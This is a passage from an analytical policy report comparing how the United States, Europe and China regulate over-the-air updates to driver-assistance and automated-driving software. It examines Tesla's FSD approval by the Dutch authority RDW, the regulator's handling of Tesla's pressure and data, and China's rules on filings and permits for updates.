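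In 2023, just after Tesla agreed to repair the driver-assistance software in more than 350,000 cars over the air, Nyce (2023) interviewed Missy Cummings, a computer scientist at George Mason University who had worked for NHTSA, for *Why the Tesla Recall Matters*. Cummings welcomed the recall but wondered how anyone would know that the update fixed the faults and did not introduce worse ones. She saw no clear way to find out under self-certification. Both of her worries came true within about two years. NHTSA's investigators could find no difference in Tesla's driver warnings after the Autopilot recall, and Volvo's camera repair damaged the brakes.

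Cummings wanted systems in which one layer catches another's mistakes. For example, backup code would block a command to turn sharply right at 80 miles an hour. She would also require advance approval for anything containing artificial intelligence, because it "never performs the same way twice". That is too strong, since a finished neural network normally gives the same output for the same input. But no two drives supply the same input, so one successful test is weaker evidence than it would be for heater software. Her rule is also broad enough, read literally, to cover a voice assistant that only changes the radio station.

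Her question is just as hard for an authority that has to approve updates, because its officials would face the same uncertain evidence as the company's engineers. "We don't know how to do that," she said of checking that a safety-critical update works and causes no new trouble. Approval would shift the burden of proof to the manufacturer, which would have to persuade someone with no stake in the release before drivers started using the update.

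### The cost of delay

Free-market groups objected to pre-market approval as soon as the 2016 policy came out. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *A Free Market Response to the Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* argues mainly that delay keeps less safe vehicles on the road longer, leading to more crashes, injuries and deaths. The institute also opposed the hybrid version. R Street Institute's *Self-driving car makers shouldn't have to ask NHTSA 'mother, may I?'* warned that, judging by the aviation authority's record, approval could take years. It also quoted NHTSA's remark that serious violations of the federal standards are rare under self-certification, as a reason for Congress to be very careful before granting the power to approve vehicles before sale.

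The argument against delay depends on the new product being safer than the one it replaces. An update that repairs a known brake fault probably makes a car safer, but one that adds a driving feature is less likely to. The Jeep owners who lost power on the road would have been better off with the old software. The Competitive Enterprise Institute was also writing about new vehicles, whereas someone waiting for an update still has the car they bought, which may be perfectly safe without it.

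Violations of the federal standards are rare, but that is weak evidence about driving software, because the standards hardly cover it. In June 2026 NHTSA proposed to drop the requirement for hand or foot brake controls in vehicles that no human will ever drive. Covington reports that the agency would still test how quickly the brakes stop the car, but that it called whether the software applies them at the right moment "an independent question". A car can therefore pass the brake test even if its software fails to stop for a stopped school bus.

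R Street's warning about years of waiting is better supported. RDW spent more than a year and a half on FSD Supervised, a single product from a single company. Yacoub argues that even strict regulators can move fast in an emergency, as the drug authority did with vaccines. But someone other than the manufacturer would have to decide which updates could use a fast route. Yacoub also argues that approval would help manufacturers, who lose sales and loyal customers when they have to recall cars. This is less convincing for over-the-air recalls, which, as Raviv notes, normally cost less than a workshop repair. Delay is a strong objection to requiring approval for every update, but a much weaker one to requiring it for a few risky updates while repairs go out immediately.

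### State bills and car dealers

Some attempts to restrict updates had little to do with safety. In March 2022 a Vermont Senate committee was considering a draft bill to limit manufacturers' freedom to send software directly to owners. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the car makers' trade group, opposed the bill in *Considerations Regarding Over the Air Updates and Federal Laws* (2022). It said manufacturers would have to update cars through dealers, or pay the dealers when they sent the software themselves. It compared this to making people return to the Apple Store for every new app. It also argued that the bill conflicted with federal copyright law and would take the manufacturers' property for the benefit of dealers.

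The Alliance opposed the bill and may have described it unfairly. But paying a dealer for an update the dealer had no part in does not make the update safer, so the bill's most likely purpose was to protect dealers' income. The Alliance wrote about convenience, cost and property rights and did not answer any safety argument, which suggests that the bill's supporters had not relied on one. A West Virginia bill also restricted updates, though its purpose is less clear.

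A rule like Vermont's would not require anyone to check the software. If it covered safety repairs and owners had to return to a workshop for them, it would probably also leave more cars unrepaired.

### Federal rules and bills in 2025 and 2026

Federal rulemaking has mostly moved away from advance checks. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, NHTSA's *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025) proposed a voluntary scheme, AV STEP, for companies that build or run vehicles with automated driving systems. NHTSA withdrew the proposal in June 2026. Covington quotes its reasons, which were that industry comments suggested few companies would join and that safety advocates thought a voluntary programme too weak.

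The agency's other recent work removes requirements. On 3 June 2026 it published 14 final rules deleting obsolete text from its regulations. It has also made four proposals to adapt the standards to vehicles without manual controls, for example by no longer requiring them to have windscreen wipers. A 2025 executive order requires agencies to take ten deregulatory actions for every new regulation, so a new federal rule on updates looks unlikely for now. The United States supported a global technical regulation for automated driving systems, which a UN forum approved in June 2026, but the regulation will have no force in American law unless NHTSA writes its own rule.

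The proposal in Congress that bears most directly on updates is a House bill, the *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*. It would require a manufacturer to complete a safety case for each version of an automated driving system. A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk. Among other things, the manufacturer would have to describe the hardware and software, the conditions in which the system can drive, and the criteria used to judge its performance, and explain how the vehicle obeys traffic laws and responds to school buses.

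Waymo's August 2025 release, which led to the school-bus recall, might have needed a new safety case under this bill. But Waymo would have written and certified the safety case itself, and NHTSA would have seen it only on request. The bill also doesn't define a "version", so a manufacturer could argue that a small update is part of a version that its existing safety case covers. And the bill applies only to systems that do the whole driving task, which excludes Tesla's FSD (Supervised) and every other driver-assistance system.

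In January 2026 Brooks (2026), of the Center for Auto Safety, told a House subcommittee that the draft would allow commercial deployment without "even minimal safety evaluation by federal authorities". According to Smart Cities Dive, he also objected that companies would not have to submit their safety cases routinely. The text introduced in February did not change that. It would also stop states from banning the sale of a system whose maker has prepared a safety case, which would remove a possible state check without adding a federal one.

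The bill would still have some value. NHTSA could call for a finished safety case as soon as it learned of a problem, though it would have to find out about the problem first. For five years, manufacturers would also have to report each quarter how many miles their automated systems had driven. NHTSA could use this mileage with crash reports to compare, at least roughly, crash rates before and after a major release.

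A subcommittee forwarded the bill on 10 February by 12 votes to 11, according to FastDemocracy's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026). *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) reports that the full Energy and Commerce Committee had still not reached a bipartisan agreement by June. Despite that paper's title, the framework it describes had passed only the House Transportation Committee, which approved it on 22 May by 62 votes to 2 as part of the BUILD America 250 Act, a $580 billion transport bill. That bill would require the Department of Transportation to write a standard for automated lorries and buses within two years. Manufacturers would have to show in a safety case that the vehicle is at least as safe as one with a human driver.

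A House committee approved a third bill, the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, by 48 votes to 1, according to Fleet Maintenance's *House committee advances Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, which includes R2R provisions*. The bill deals with recalls but, as Peters and colleagues note, contains no major provisions on automated vehicles. Under the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7389* (2026), NHTSA would have to work on raising repair rates, and owners could choose to receive recall notices electronically. Electronic notices would suit over-the-air repairs, which often arrive before a mailed recall notice.

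House leaders planned to combine this bill with the transport bill, but the transport bill had not become law by 18 November. Wilson (2026) reported in *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* that campaigners wanted the Democrats to abandon it after their gains in the midterm elections. Rick Larsen, the Democrat likely to chair the committee next, said he would not start from scratch. Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

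The NTSB, which can only make recommendations, has asked for more federal control of driver assistance. In March 2026 it reported on two fatal crashes, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, in which drivers had relied too heavily on BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free system. It called for federal performance standards for such systems, along with crash data recording and better monitoring of drivers' attention. A performance standard would give NHTSA something to test an update against, which it largely lacks today, though none of these measures would give an official control over release dates. By mid-2026 NHTSA had not responded.

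## How does Europe approve driving software before and after it reaches cars?

Under European type approval, only some later changes to a car's software need an authority's approval, and the manufacturer is the first to judge whether a change does. UN Regulation 156 sets out the procedure. The main test of European approval so far is Tesla's FSD (Supervised), which the Dutch vehicle authority RDW approved in April 2026 and let Tesla modify in November.

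### From audit to approval

UN Regulation 156, in force since January 2021 (UN, 2021), applies to cars, lorries, buses, trailers and farm vehicles that accept software updates. A manufacturer must first have a software update management system, which is an audited process for identifying, checking and recording updates. The company describes this process to an authority, demonstrates it and signs a declaration. In the Regulation's one-sentence model declaration, the company attests that the necessary processes "are installed and will be maintained".

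If the authority is satisfied, it issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. It can recheck the company at any time and withdraw the certificate if the company no longer meets the requirements. The company must be able to work out which cars an update is for, whether it suits their existing hardware and software, and which other systems depend on the part it changes. The authority also tests a sample vehicle to see whether the company has done what its documents describe. The rules set no minimum test period, but the company has to show that its methods for checking software are "appropriate" and record that each update passed.

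A car's steering, brakes and many other systems are approved separately. To show which software a car has, the manufacturer can give the software behind each approval an identifier called an RXSWIN. The X stands for the number of the relevant UN regulation, so the identifier for steering software, which Regulation 79 covers, would be R79SWIN. An inspector can read the identifier through the car's diagnostic port, and the manufacturer must keep a register of the software versions it covers. But the identifier has to change only when an update leads to a new or extended approval. Two cars with the same identifier can therefore run different steering code, as long as the manufacturer concluded that the difference didn't matter for the approval.

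The manufacturer reaches that conclusion before each release. It must assess whether the update affects any approved system, changes any value the approval rests on, or adds or alters functions compared with the approved car. It must also consider whether the old test results still cover the car. Its file on the update must state the purpose, the systems the update may affect, which of those have approvals, and whether the company asked an authority to approve the change.

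If the update affects an approval, the manufacturer returns to the authority that granted it. The authority can decide that the modified vehicle still complies, or ask for a new test report, and then confirm, extend or refuse the approval. Regulation 156 has a clause on this for the update system, and the regulations on steering, braking and other functions have matching clauses. If the manufacturer concludes that the update affects no approval, it keeps the documentation, informs the owner and sends the software.

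### What depends on the manufacturer's answer

European law therefore requires approval before release for some updates but not others, and the manufacturer decides, through its own assessment, which updates need it. An authority can ask to see the file, but it needs a reason to ask. A company that released two to seven updates a month, as Ford does in the United States, would send out 72 to 252 during the life of one certificate. An auditor renewing the certificate could read a sample of those files, but by then most of the updates would have been in cars for months or years.

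This procedure would have caught some of the American failures described earlier more easily than others. Tesla's "rolling stop" would have been the easiest, because the company deliberately added the function and could hardly have denied that it changed how the car behaved at a stop sign. Volvo's camera repair, which damaged the brakes, would have been harder to catch. Volvo would have had to record that the update touched the brake software and ask whether the old brake tests still applied. If its engineers believed the new version braked like the old one, they could honestly have answered yes, and no authority would have seen the update. Volvo also sells cars in Europe, so it already needed a certified update process when it released that software in April 2025, and it presumably doesn't use a weaker one for American cars. The procedure would have caught the problem with the Jeep patch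 only if someone at the company had noticed that the communications module could disrupt the hybrid computer.

So the procedure is good at catching changes a manufacturer intends but poor at catching accidental ones. A manufacturer that finds an update affects an approval also has to spend time and pay fees, and may be refused. But if it wrongly finds no effect, it risks losing its certificate and may have to recall cars that no longer match their approval. How much these risks worry a manufacturer depends on how often authorities check.

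The UN has been revising these rules. Under the 2021 text, a manufacturer that doesn't store the identification numbers in the car must declare its software versions to the authority and renew the declaration whenever they change. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*, an entry in a database of vehicle regulations, describes a proposal to delete the repeated declarations because manufacturers will declare software versions under each separate regulation. The same document interprets the newer version of Regulation 156 as requiring an identification number for every approval that the manufacturer assesses when it updates cars already on the road, unless it plans no updates for that system. According to the UN's *Amendements au Règlement de l’ONU n° 156* (2026), a set of amendments became binding on 4 June 2026, after no participating country objected within six months.

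A further draft, GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations Nos. 13, 13-H, 79, 89, 130* (2026), would add provisions on software updates to thirteen regulations. Manufacturers would have to tell the test bodies which hardware and software influence a system's performance. An authority could then check more easily whether a later update had changed something relevant to the approval, but the manufacturer would still make the first assessment.

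### What RDW approved

FSD (Supervised) comes under UN Regulation 171, which covers advanced driver-assistance systems. Electrek reports that the regulation requires measures against driver overreliance, including visual, audible and physical warnings, and that Tesla must report safety-critical incidents to RDW and send performance reports at least once a year.

Tesla's system did not fit the regulation. Traficom (2026), the Finnish transport agency, explains that the current rules let drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways but require them to hold it elsewhere, whereas Tesla's system allows hands-off driving on ordinary roads too. The system can also match its speed to surrounding traffic when it cannot reliably determine the speed limit. The rules are written for several separate functions, while Tesla's software drives as a single system.

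RDW therefore used an exemption. Article 39 of *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018), the main EU law on vehicle approval, lets an authority approve technology that conflicts with existing rules. The manufacturer must show that the technology is at least as safe and clean as those rules require. Ford's BlueCruise got its European approval the same way.

The review took more than 18 months. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, which the authority published in June after questions in the Dutch parliament, describes more than 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads, in heavy city traffic and extreme weather. RDW carried out more than 1,000 test runs with its own equipment. It also used Tesla's data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe, checked how Tesla collected it and had its own experts review the statistics.

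However, the review's central comparison may not show how safe FSD (Supervised) is with ordinary owners. RDW compared test vehicles running the system with recent Teslas that lacked it. Ordinary owners in Europe could not use the system before April, so trained drivers probably supervised most of the test kilometres. Traficom calls the driver's monitoring and intervention the system's "primary means of risk management". If that is right, the test results reflect both the software and unusually good supervision. An owner who has commuted with the system for six months may watch the road less closely than a trained driver.

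RDW's description of the result also became more modest. In April it wrote that strict monitoring of the driver made the system "safer than other driver assistance systems". By June the wording was "at least as safe". The difference may come from the translation, but the June wording is closer to what Article 39 requires and much easier to support.

After the approval, RDW raised the reporting frequency from yearly to monthly, at least for now. In June it reported that nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million kilometres without "relevant incidents". How much this shows depends on how rare serious crashes are. The monthly reports are arguably the most useful part of the arrangement, because they cover ordinary owners.

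### From one country to twenty-seven

The approval of 10 April was valid only in the Netherlands. Other EU countries could each decide to recognise it straight away, and by November ten countries, including the Netherlands, allowed the system. For the approval to apply across the EU, the European Commission must authorise it after national representatives vote in the Technical Committee – Motor Vehicles. The vote passes if at least 15 of the 27 countries, together representing at least 65% of the EU's population, support it.

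In June, Traficom expected the vote in October. It has since been delayed and may take place on 15 December, according to the *Q&A* (2026) from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety organisation.

If the Commission authorises an exemption for Tesla, other manufacturers would also be affected, because the Commission must then adapt the ordinary rules to the new technology. Traficom expects this to take about two years, after which any manufacturer could use the same technology. One persuasive application to one national authority can therefore start a change in the law for the whole industry. This is a sensible way to keep rules up to date if the first authority judges the application correctly.

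National recognition could have worked like a staged rollout, with Dutch drivers going first and other countries waiting for the results. The safety council asked other governments to wait for evidence from Dutch roads, but several went ahead within months. Finland was slower to act. Traficom pointed out that waiting would affect few people, since only about 6,500 Finnish cars, or 0.24% of the country's passenger cars, could use the system.

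### The objections

ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* criticises both the approval procedure and the product. The committee meets in private, and road-safety groups have no formal way to address it. Europe also has no equivalent of America's NTSB to investigate what goes wrong after approval. ETSC wanted the Commission to hold open discussions on hands-off driving outside motorways before any vote. It noted that Britain and Japan had already asked the UN to pause work on wider rules for such systems until countries had more experience with the systems now allowed.

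The European Transport Safety Council's (ETSC) objections to Tesla FSD Supervised mostly concern drivers. It argues that drivers become worse at supervising an assistance system as the system drives better, and that cameras watching the driver reduce this problem without removing it. In its letter to RDW, *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), the council asked how the car knows that a driver's hands are free, and what happens if one of them is holding a phone. It also asked whether RDW had tested the system at night and in other countries, and how RDW had assessed drivers' overconfidence after weeks or months of use. It cited American research that found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes.

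The letter also asked whether RDW knew of NHTSA's investigations into how FSD handles impaired cameras and red lights. RDW says the European software differs from the American version, so people shouldn't compare them directly. That is a fair reply, but it also means that Tesla's American safety record, good or bad, is weak evidence of how safe the software is in Europe.

Traficom was more favourable to the system. It accepted that the software often makes safer decisions than a human and reacts faster in many situations. But it worried about sudden mistakes by the car. A driver whose hands are off the wheel must first grip it, possibly while the system is turning it, before correcting the car's course. Tesla warns in its manual that the car may suddenly make unexpected manoeuvres. Traficom also questioned overtaking on two-way roads with bends and hills, where the cameras may not see far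 enough. An authority could test these objections, for instance by measuring how long ordinary drivers take to regain control on an icy road.

Only the objection about speeding led to a change. The system approved in April let drivers set it to exceed the detected limit by up to 50%, so it could drive at 120 km/h on an 80 km/h road. Sweden, France, Croatia and the safety council questioned this, though Croatia later approved the system. The official justification was that the car sometimes misreads speed limits and would otherwise drive too slowly. Tesla also argued that a car keeping strictly to the limit could disrupt faster traffic. Traficom recognised that the setting also made deliberate speeding possible, and that speeding is already very common in Finland.

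### The November update

On 3 November RDW announced that it had "assessed and approved changes" to the system. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reported that Tesla had asked for them. The system can now exceed the speed limit by at most 10%, down from 50%, so a car on an 80 km/h road can do 88 km/h. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026), the setting returns to zero each time the car starts, and other speed-related functions are off by default. The system has also been renamed Tesla Assisted Driving. Tesla delivers these changes over the air to cars with its newer computer.

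RDW concluded that the changes would not harm how the system works or how the car drives. 凤凰网 reported that RDW did not need to amend the approval document because the original approval still covered the same conditions. RDW then informed the nine other countries that rely on its approval.

This is the clearest example so far of European control over an update to driving software. RDW reviewed the change before release and cleared it without a new approval. That makes sense for a reduction, since a system that RDW judged acceptable at 50% over the limit is unlikely to become unacceptable at 10%. But if the approval document covers both settings, it may also allow Tesla to raise the maximum again later. RDW would presumably want to review that change too. Whether Tesla would have to ask depends on what the document says, and it isn't public.

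It also raises a question about the April review. If the larger margin was necessary because the car misreads speed limits, cutting it to 10% should cause problems. A car that mistakes a 50 km/h road for a 30 km/h one could previously drive at 45 km/h, and now drives at 33 km/h unless the driver intervenes. If the cut causes no problems, RDW could have insisted on 10% from the start.

Tesla made the change under pressure from the coming vote. Germany had offered to support EU approval if Tesla renamed the system and limited the excess to 10%, and Tesla did both. Italy has also announced its support. If all ten countries that already allow the system vote in favour, Germany and Italy would bring the total to 12, three short of the number required. Other governments, whose votes Tesla needed, obtained a safety restriction that 18 months of Dutch review had not produced. This is a good argument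 for involving more than one authority in a decision of this size, though doing so for routine updates would be slow.

### Pressure on the regulator

In October 2026 Reuters published an investigation based on hundreds of pages of emails between Tesla and regulators in seven European countries. Claims Journal reprinted it as *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026). *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026) describes the Dutch exchanges in more detail.

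In November 2024 a Tesla employee told RDW that starting vehicle tests by the end of the month was "mission critical for our leadership", who would "measure the goodwill" of the regulator by whether it met the date. The following April, Tesla objected to a €365,000 invoice for five months of work. It said it would withhold payment until it received an hour-by-hour account of every RDW employee's time, and it objected to paying for five of them to visit its factory near Berlin. A week later someone at RDW invited Tesla to suggest how the authority "might adjust or reduce the required effort moving forward".

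Tesla also argued that RDW could rely on the company's test reports instead of sending an inspector to watch the tests, and RDW offered to watch some tests remotely. When Tesla resisted a meeting about its over-the-air updates, an RDW employee replied that the authority did not want to "dive too deep in technical details" and did not "question the quality and process for OTA's".

Five experts on automated vehicle regulation read the emails for Reuters, and the conciliatory tone made them doubt RDW's impartiality. RDW did not comment on the emails but said that it assesses every manufacturer's systems "objectively and independently" and that contact with manufacturers is a routine part of its work.

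Some of the emails matter more than others. Watching a test by video is a small concession, and polite emails are normal between people who have to work together for a year and a half. The offer to reduce the effort is more worrying because it followed a complaint about money, and the amount of testing should depend on the risk. The remark about updates matters most. The April approval covered a system that Tesla intends to keep changing, so how Tesla decides which changes need approval was one of the most important things to examine. RDW may have had a good reason to leave this out if an earlier audit under Regulation 156 had already covered it. Even then, a general audit of a company's updates is weak grounds for trusting it with a new kind of driving software.

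There is also evidence that RDW resisted pressure from Tesla. In November 2025 Tesla named RDW in a post on X, and according to Reuters the company used social media to mobilise its enthusiasts to demand quick approvals. RDW replied that Tesla was due to demonstrate compliance in February 2026 but that nobody yet knew whether the schedule would hold. The schedule slipped, and the approval came in April. If RDW had simply given in, it would probably have finished sooner and tested less. When Tesla again announced an expected date, RDW responded publicly that it normally doesn't comment on applications because the information can move markets.

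Manufacturers cover the authority's costs for these reviews in Europe, which avoids the shortage of money and staff that NHTSA expected if it ever had to approve vehicles. If the other months had cost as much as those five, the whole review would have come to about €1.3 million, a small sum for Tesla. But the invoice dispute also shows a weakness in billing by the hour, which gives the applicant a reason to argue about every hour. A fixed fee, due before the review starts, would remove most of the leverage an applicant gets from disputing the bill.

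### Secrecy

Outsiders have few ways to judge whether the pressure affected the result. In June, *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data* (Stan, 2026) reported on an earlier Reuters investigation into safety figures that Tesla had shown to Dutch and Swedish regulators. Ten of the 11 traffic-safety researchers whom Reuters consulted were critical of the figures, according to *Minister won’t review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns* (Gore-Langton, 2026). The Dutch infrastructure minister, Vincent Karremans, refused to pause or reopen the approval. RDW denied that Tesla had supplied misleading data (*Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data*, NL Times, 2026).

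Tesla's later research for Europe has obvious flaws. It compared FSD cars supervised by Tesla's professional drivers with cars driven by ordinary owners. The FSD cars had covered too few miles to compare crash rates, so Tesla instead counted behaviour such as honking, hard braking and infrequent use of the indicators. Seven researchers told Reuters that the study gave no evidence for Tesla's main claim, that the system prevents fatal crashes.

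Tesla distributed that research to other countries after the Dutch approval, so its faults don't prove that RDW's decision rested on bad data. RDW says it validated Tesla's data collection and ran its own tests. Both sides could be right if RDW relied on better data than Tesla gave everyone else. But RDW says it can't always publish details because manufacturers share commercially sensitive information. The headline of Carscoops' *Tesla Asked The Dutch To Promise Its FSD Data Would Never Go* (2026) suggests that Tesla wanted a guarantee of confidentiality. Other authorities can ask to see the documents, as Traficom did, but independent researchers have to rely on RDW's account.

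Some secrecy is reasonable, since a rival could learn a lot from a description of how the software works. Knowing how often drivers had to intervene, or how long they took to do so, probably wouldn't help a rival much. Regulation 156 requires authorities to treat a manufacturer's technical know-how as confidential, but a summary of test results need not reveal any.

### Capacity

RDW had the staff to examine one product thoroughly, but updates could require more testing each year than the initial review did. That review took 3,000 hours of testing, nearly two years' work for one full-time employee. If Tesla sent RDW one substantial update a month and RDW spent a tenth of the original effort on each, it would need 3,600 hours of testing a year. Nine other countries already rely on RDW's approval, and a yes vote would extend that approval to the remaining 17. RDW could hire more people and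 charge Tesla for them, but the emails suggest that Tesla would contest the bill.

More likely, RDW will study a few updates closely and accept Tesla's assessment of the others. The monthly reports could help it choose which ones to study, provided they give the software version in each car and somebody compares the figures before and after each release. Once the ordinary rules change and other manufacturers can apply for the same kind of approval, authorities across Europe will have to make the same choice for many more cars.

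## How do China and Japan require clearance for updates?

China requires manufacturers to register an over-the-air update with two authorities before sending it, and some updates also need a permit. Japan requires permission only if an update makes more than a minor change to the performance of equipment such as brakes or steering. In both countries, as in Europe, the manufacturer initially decides which category an update belongs to. Neither country sets a minimum test period or lets an official choose the release date.

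### The Chinese notice of February 2025

Two Chinese authorities share responsibility for car software. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) approves new models, and the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) oversees recalls. MIIT was already worried about updates in 2021, when it issued general guidance on connected cars. An explanation of that guidance, 中国电子报's *开展准入管理 推动智能网联汽车产业创新发展* (2021), listed updates among the risks because changing a car's functions or performance can introduce new dangers.

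The notice of February 2025 set out a detailed procedure and took effect immediately, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Notice on Strengthening the Admission, Recall, and Software Over-the-Air Upgrade Management*. 中国电子报's *推动智能网联汽车产业持续健康发展* (2025), a question-and-answer guide, gives the authorities' reasons. Driver assistance had spread from motorways to complicated city streets, and manufacturers were sending updates more often. MIIT had dealt with new cars and SAMR with cars already on the road, but an update can give a three-year-old car a function MIIT has never examined. The two authorities now share their update records. They also said they wanted to give companies predictable rules and reduce their paperwork.

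Under the notice, a company first assesses what an update affects. An update that changes the car's main technical parameters needs a product change permit as well as the usual filing. Updates to automated driving functions, which China classes as level 3 and above, need a permit under the rules for admitting new products. An update that repairs a defect must follow the recall rules, and the company must immediately stop making and selling the defective cars.

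The list of parameters therefore determines which updates need MIIT's approval. The notice lengthened the list, and CMS says the additions cover sensing and positioning, driver assistance, parking assistance, emergency assistance, communication between the car and its driver, and the operating system for driving functions. An earlier draft, 工业和信息化部、市场监管总局's *关于进一步加强智能网联汽车准入、召回及软件在线升级管理的通知*, allowed the authorities to adjust the parameters as standards changed, so they could bring more updates under approval without a new law.

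The recall route avoids much of the delay that approval could cause for urgent repairs. If a repair changes a main technical parameter, the company needs a permit before it can resume production. The guide does not require the repair to wait for that permit, so owners can get the fix while MIIT decides whether the factory may build cars to the new specification. The guide describes the recall route as a way to keep the system flexible when a fix is urgent.

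But halting production is expensive, so a manufacturer has a strong reason to describe a defect fix as an improvement. The notice sets no penalties of its own, and the general penalties vary widely. CMS reports that a company that fails to file required information or a recall plan, and then fails to comply with an order to correct this, faces a fine of 50,000 to 200,000 yuan, at most roughly the price of one family car. Refusing to cooperate with a defect investigation can bring a fine of up to a million yuan and, in severe cases, the loss of a licence.

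### What a company must test and file

The notice's technical annex, *智能网联汽车产品准入、召回及软件在线升级管理与技术指南*, issued by MIIT and the State Administration for Market Regulation, requires "sufficient" testing of driver-assistance systems. It lists simulation, closed-track, public-road and cybersecurity tests, but doesn't specify how many hours or kilometres. For updates, the company must verify the functions and code, protect the package from tampering and make sure the car is in a safe state during installation. A company applying for approval of a model may submit its own report for any test that no national standard covers. MIIT's review is therefore less independent than it sounds, particularly for new driving functions, because standards tend to arrive after the technology.

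The filing must state the update's purpose, the systems, functions and parameters the update changes, and the company's assessment of its effects. Each update needs a unique identifier so that officials can trace it. The company files with MIIT through one online system and with SAMR through another. The Chinese authorities therefore have the assessment before any owner installs the software, whereas in Europe a manufacturer that finds no effect on an approval keeps this kind of assessment in its own files.

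In the Volvo case, a complete filing would have shown officials that a camera repair also changed the brake software, but the Chinese procedure doesn't require anyone to ask why. A filing for the Jeep patch would probably have revealed nothing, because a company can only describe the effects it has noticed.

China also requires testing after a car goes on sale. Early in the sale of a new model with driver assistance, the manufacturer is supposed to carry out "sandbox testing" under SAMR's supervision. The company submits a test plan, a risk assessment and earlier results. It then looks for hazards it had not identified, including sudden changes in traffic, and tries to reproduce failures seen elsewhere in the market. The guide says this testing should generally last no more than 24 months. Cars remain on sale throughout.

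In China, manufacturers must report crashes that happen while driver assistance is in use within 48 hours, or within 24 if someone is hurt or killed or the crash has a major social impact. They also report each quarter how many cars have the system, how long it operated in total and how far the cars drove with it active. Officials can therefore calculate a crash rate for driver assistance. To judge a particular update, they would also need to know which software version each car was running.

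### Public beta tests and the August draft

On 16 April 2025 MIIT met nearly 60 representatives of car makers. Reuters, which saw a transcript, reported that manufacturers would no longer be allowed to test and improve driver-assistance systems through updates to customers' cars without official approval. Less than three weeks earlier, three people had died when a Xiaomi SU7 crashed seconds after its driver took over from the driver-assistance system.

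In a public beta test, customers test unfinished software on public roads, as Tesla's early-access drivers did with FSD Beta. A good safety argument against this is that other road users never agreed to take part. But the early-access group kept the false-braking fault in version 10.3 from reaching the rest of Tesla's customers. A company that can't use volunteers needs more test drivers of its own or a cautious staged rollout of finished software. The limits as reported do not clearly forbid such a rollout if the company has tested the software properly and has any permit it needs.

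Four months later, the two authorities proposed a written rule, which SAMR released for comment on 13 August (Ge, 2025, *China Solicits Feedback on Draft Rules for Intelligent Connected Vehicle Control*). The draft, *关于加强智能网联新能源汽车产品召回、生产一致性监督管理与规范宣传的通知* (市场监管总局、工业和信息化部, 2025), would forbid companies to send any update before filing it, to send customers software they had not tested thoroughly, or to use an update to hide a defect. The authorities would also act if an update differed from its filing.

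The draft goes further on driver monitoring and would require cars to detect when drivers take their hands off the wheel or fall asleep. Possible responses include spoken warnings, lower speeds, stopping at the roadside and disabling driver assistance. Companies would be barred from letting owners turn the monitoring off and from designing systems that turn it off automatically. This rule would have prohibited an update like Tesla's Autopilot remedy if, as NHTSA suggested in its letter, drivers could easily reverse part of it.

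Under another provision, SAMR targets companies that update often for spot checks and special inspections. A company may update often because it releases software before it is ready, or because it fixes problems promptly in small steps. If the number of updates alone triggers inspections, manufacturers have a reason to combine small changes into one large release, which is harder to test and delays some repairs. SAMR could avoid this by choosing companies based on how many of their updates correct earlier ones.

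The authorities do not appear to have adopted the draft. The consultation has closed, according to 中国汽车报's *向前一步”、“向深一尺” 智能网联汽车驶向监管深水区*, but ResearchInChina's *Smart Car OTA Industry Report, 2025-2026* still describes the text as a draft for comment. The February notice already requires filing and sufficient testing, and lets SAMR inspect updates for concealed defects, so the draft would mainly add the explicit ban on sending out poorly tested software, the stricter rules on driver monitoring and the extra attention to companies that update often.

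ResearchInChina also reports that a mandatory standard setting general technical requirements for vehicle software updates took effect on 1 January 2026, along with a voluntary standard for over-the-air recalls. A mandatory safety standard for driver-assistance systems is due in January 2027. It could make MIIT's permits more demanding, because manufacturers may rely on their own test reports only where no national standard provides a test.

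### A change to automatic lane changing

Suppose a car changes lanes only when the driver uses the indicator, and the manufacturer wants to let the car start lane changes itself. The driver would still have to supervise, so the function would remain driver assistance. In China, the manufacturer would first work out which control units and functions the update affects, then test it. Because the car would start a movement that the driver hasn't requested, the annex also requires the manufacturer to ensure that the car's behaviour is lawful and reasonable.

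The expanded parameter list includes driving-assistance functions, so this new kind of lane change would very probably need a product change permit. For a new model, a company submits the parameters, test reports and a written promise that everything is accurate. MIIT then announces the application publicly and conducts a technical review. A change permit presumably involves similar steps. After receiving the permit, the company would file the update with both authorities.

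The company would then tell owners what the update was for, what would change, how long installation would take and which functions they couldn't use in the meantime. Each owner would have to agree before installation, and the company would have to tell them afterwards whether the update had worked. If a car later crashed while the system was in use, the 24- or 48-hour reporting deadline would apply.

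A smaller change could be much easier to release. If no listed parameter recorded the size of the gap in traffic that the car waits for, an update that only made it wait for a larger gap would need just a filing. So would an update that made it accept a smaller gap, which could be far more dangerous. The parameter list is only a rough guide to risk, and catching a dangerous change depends largely on whether somebody reads the filing.

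Suppose the manufacturer finds that cars have been moving into the path of motorcycles. The update then counts as a recall, and the company has to stop making and selling cars with the fault. It may send the repair under the recall rules, but if the repair changes a main technical parameter, production can't restart until MIIT grants a permit. If a future version drove without supervision, even if only on motorways, it would count as automated driving and need a permit under the product-admission rules.

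### Japan's permission system

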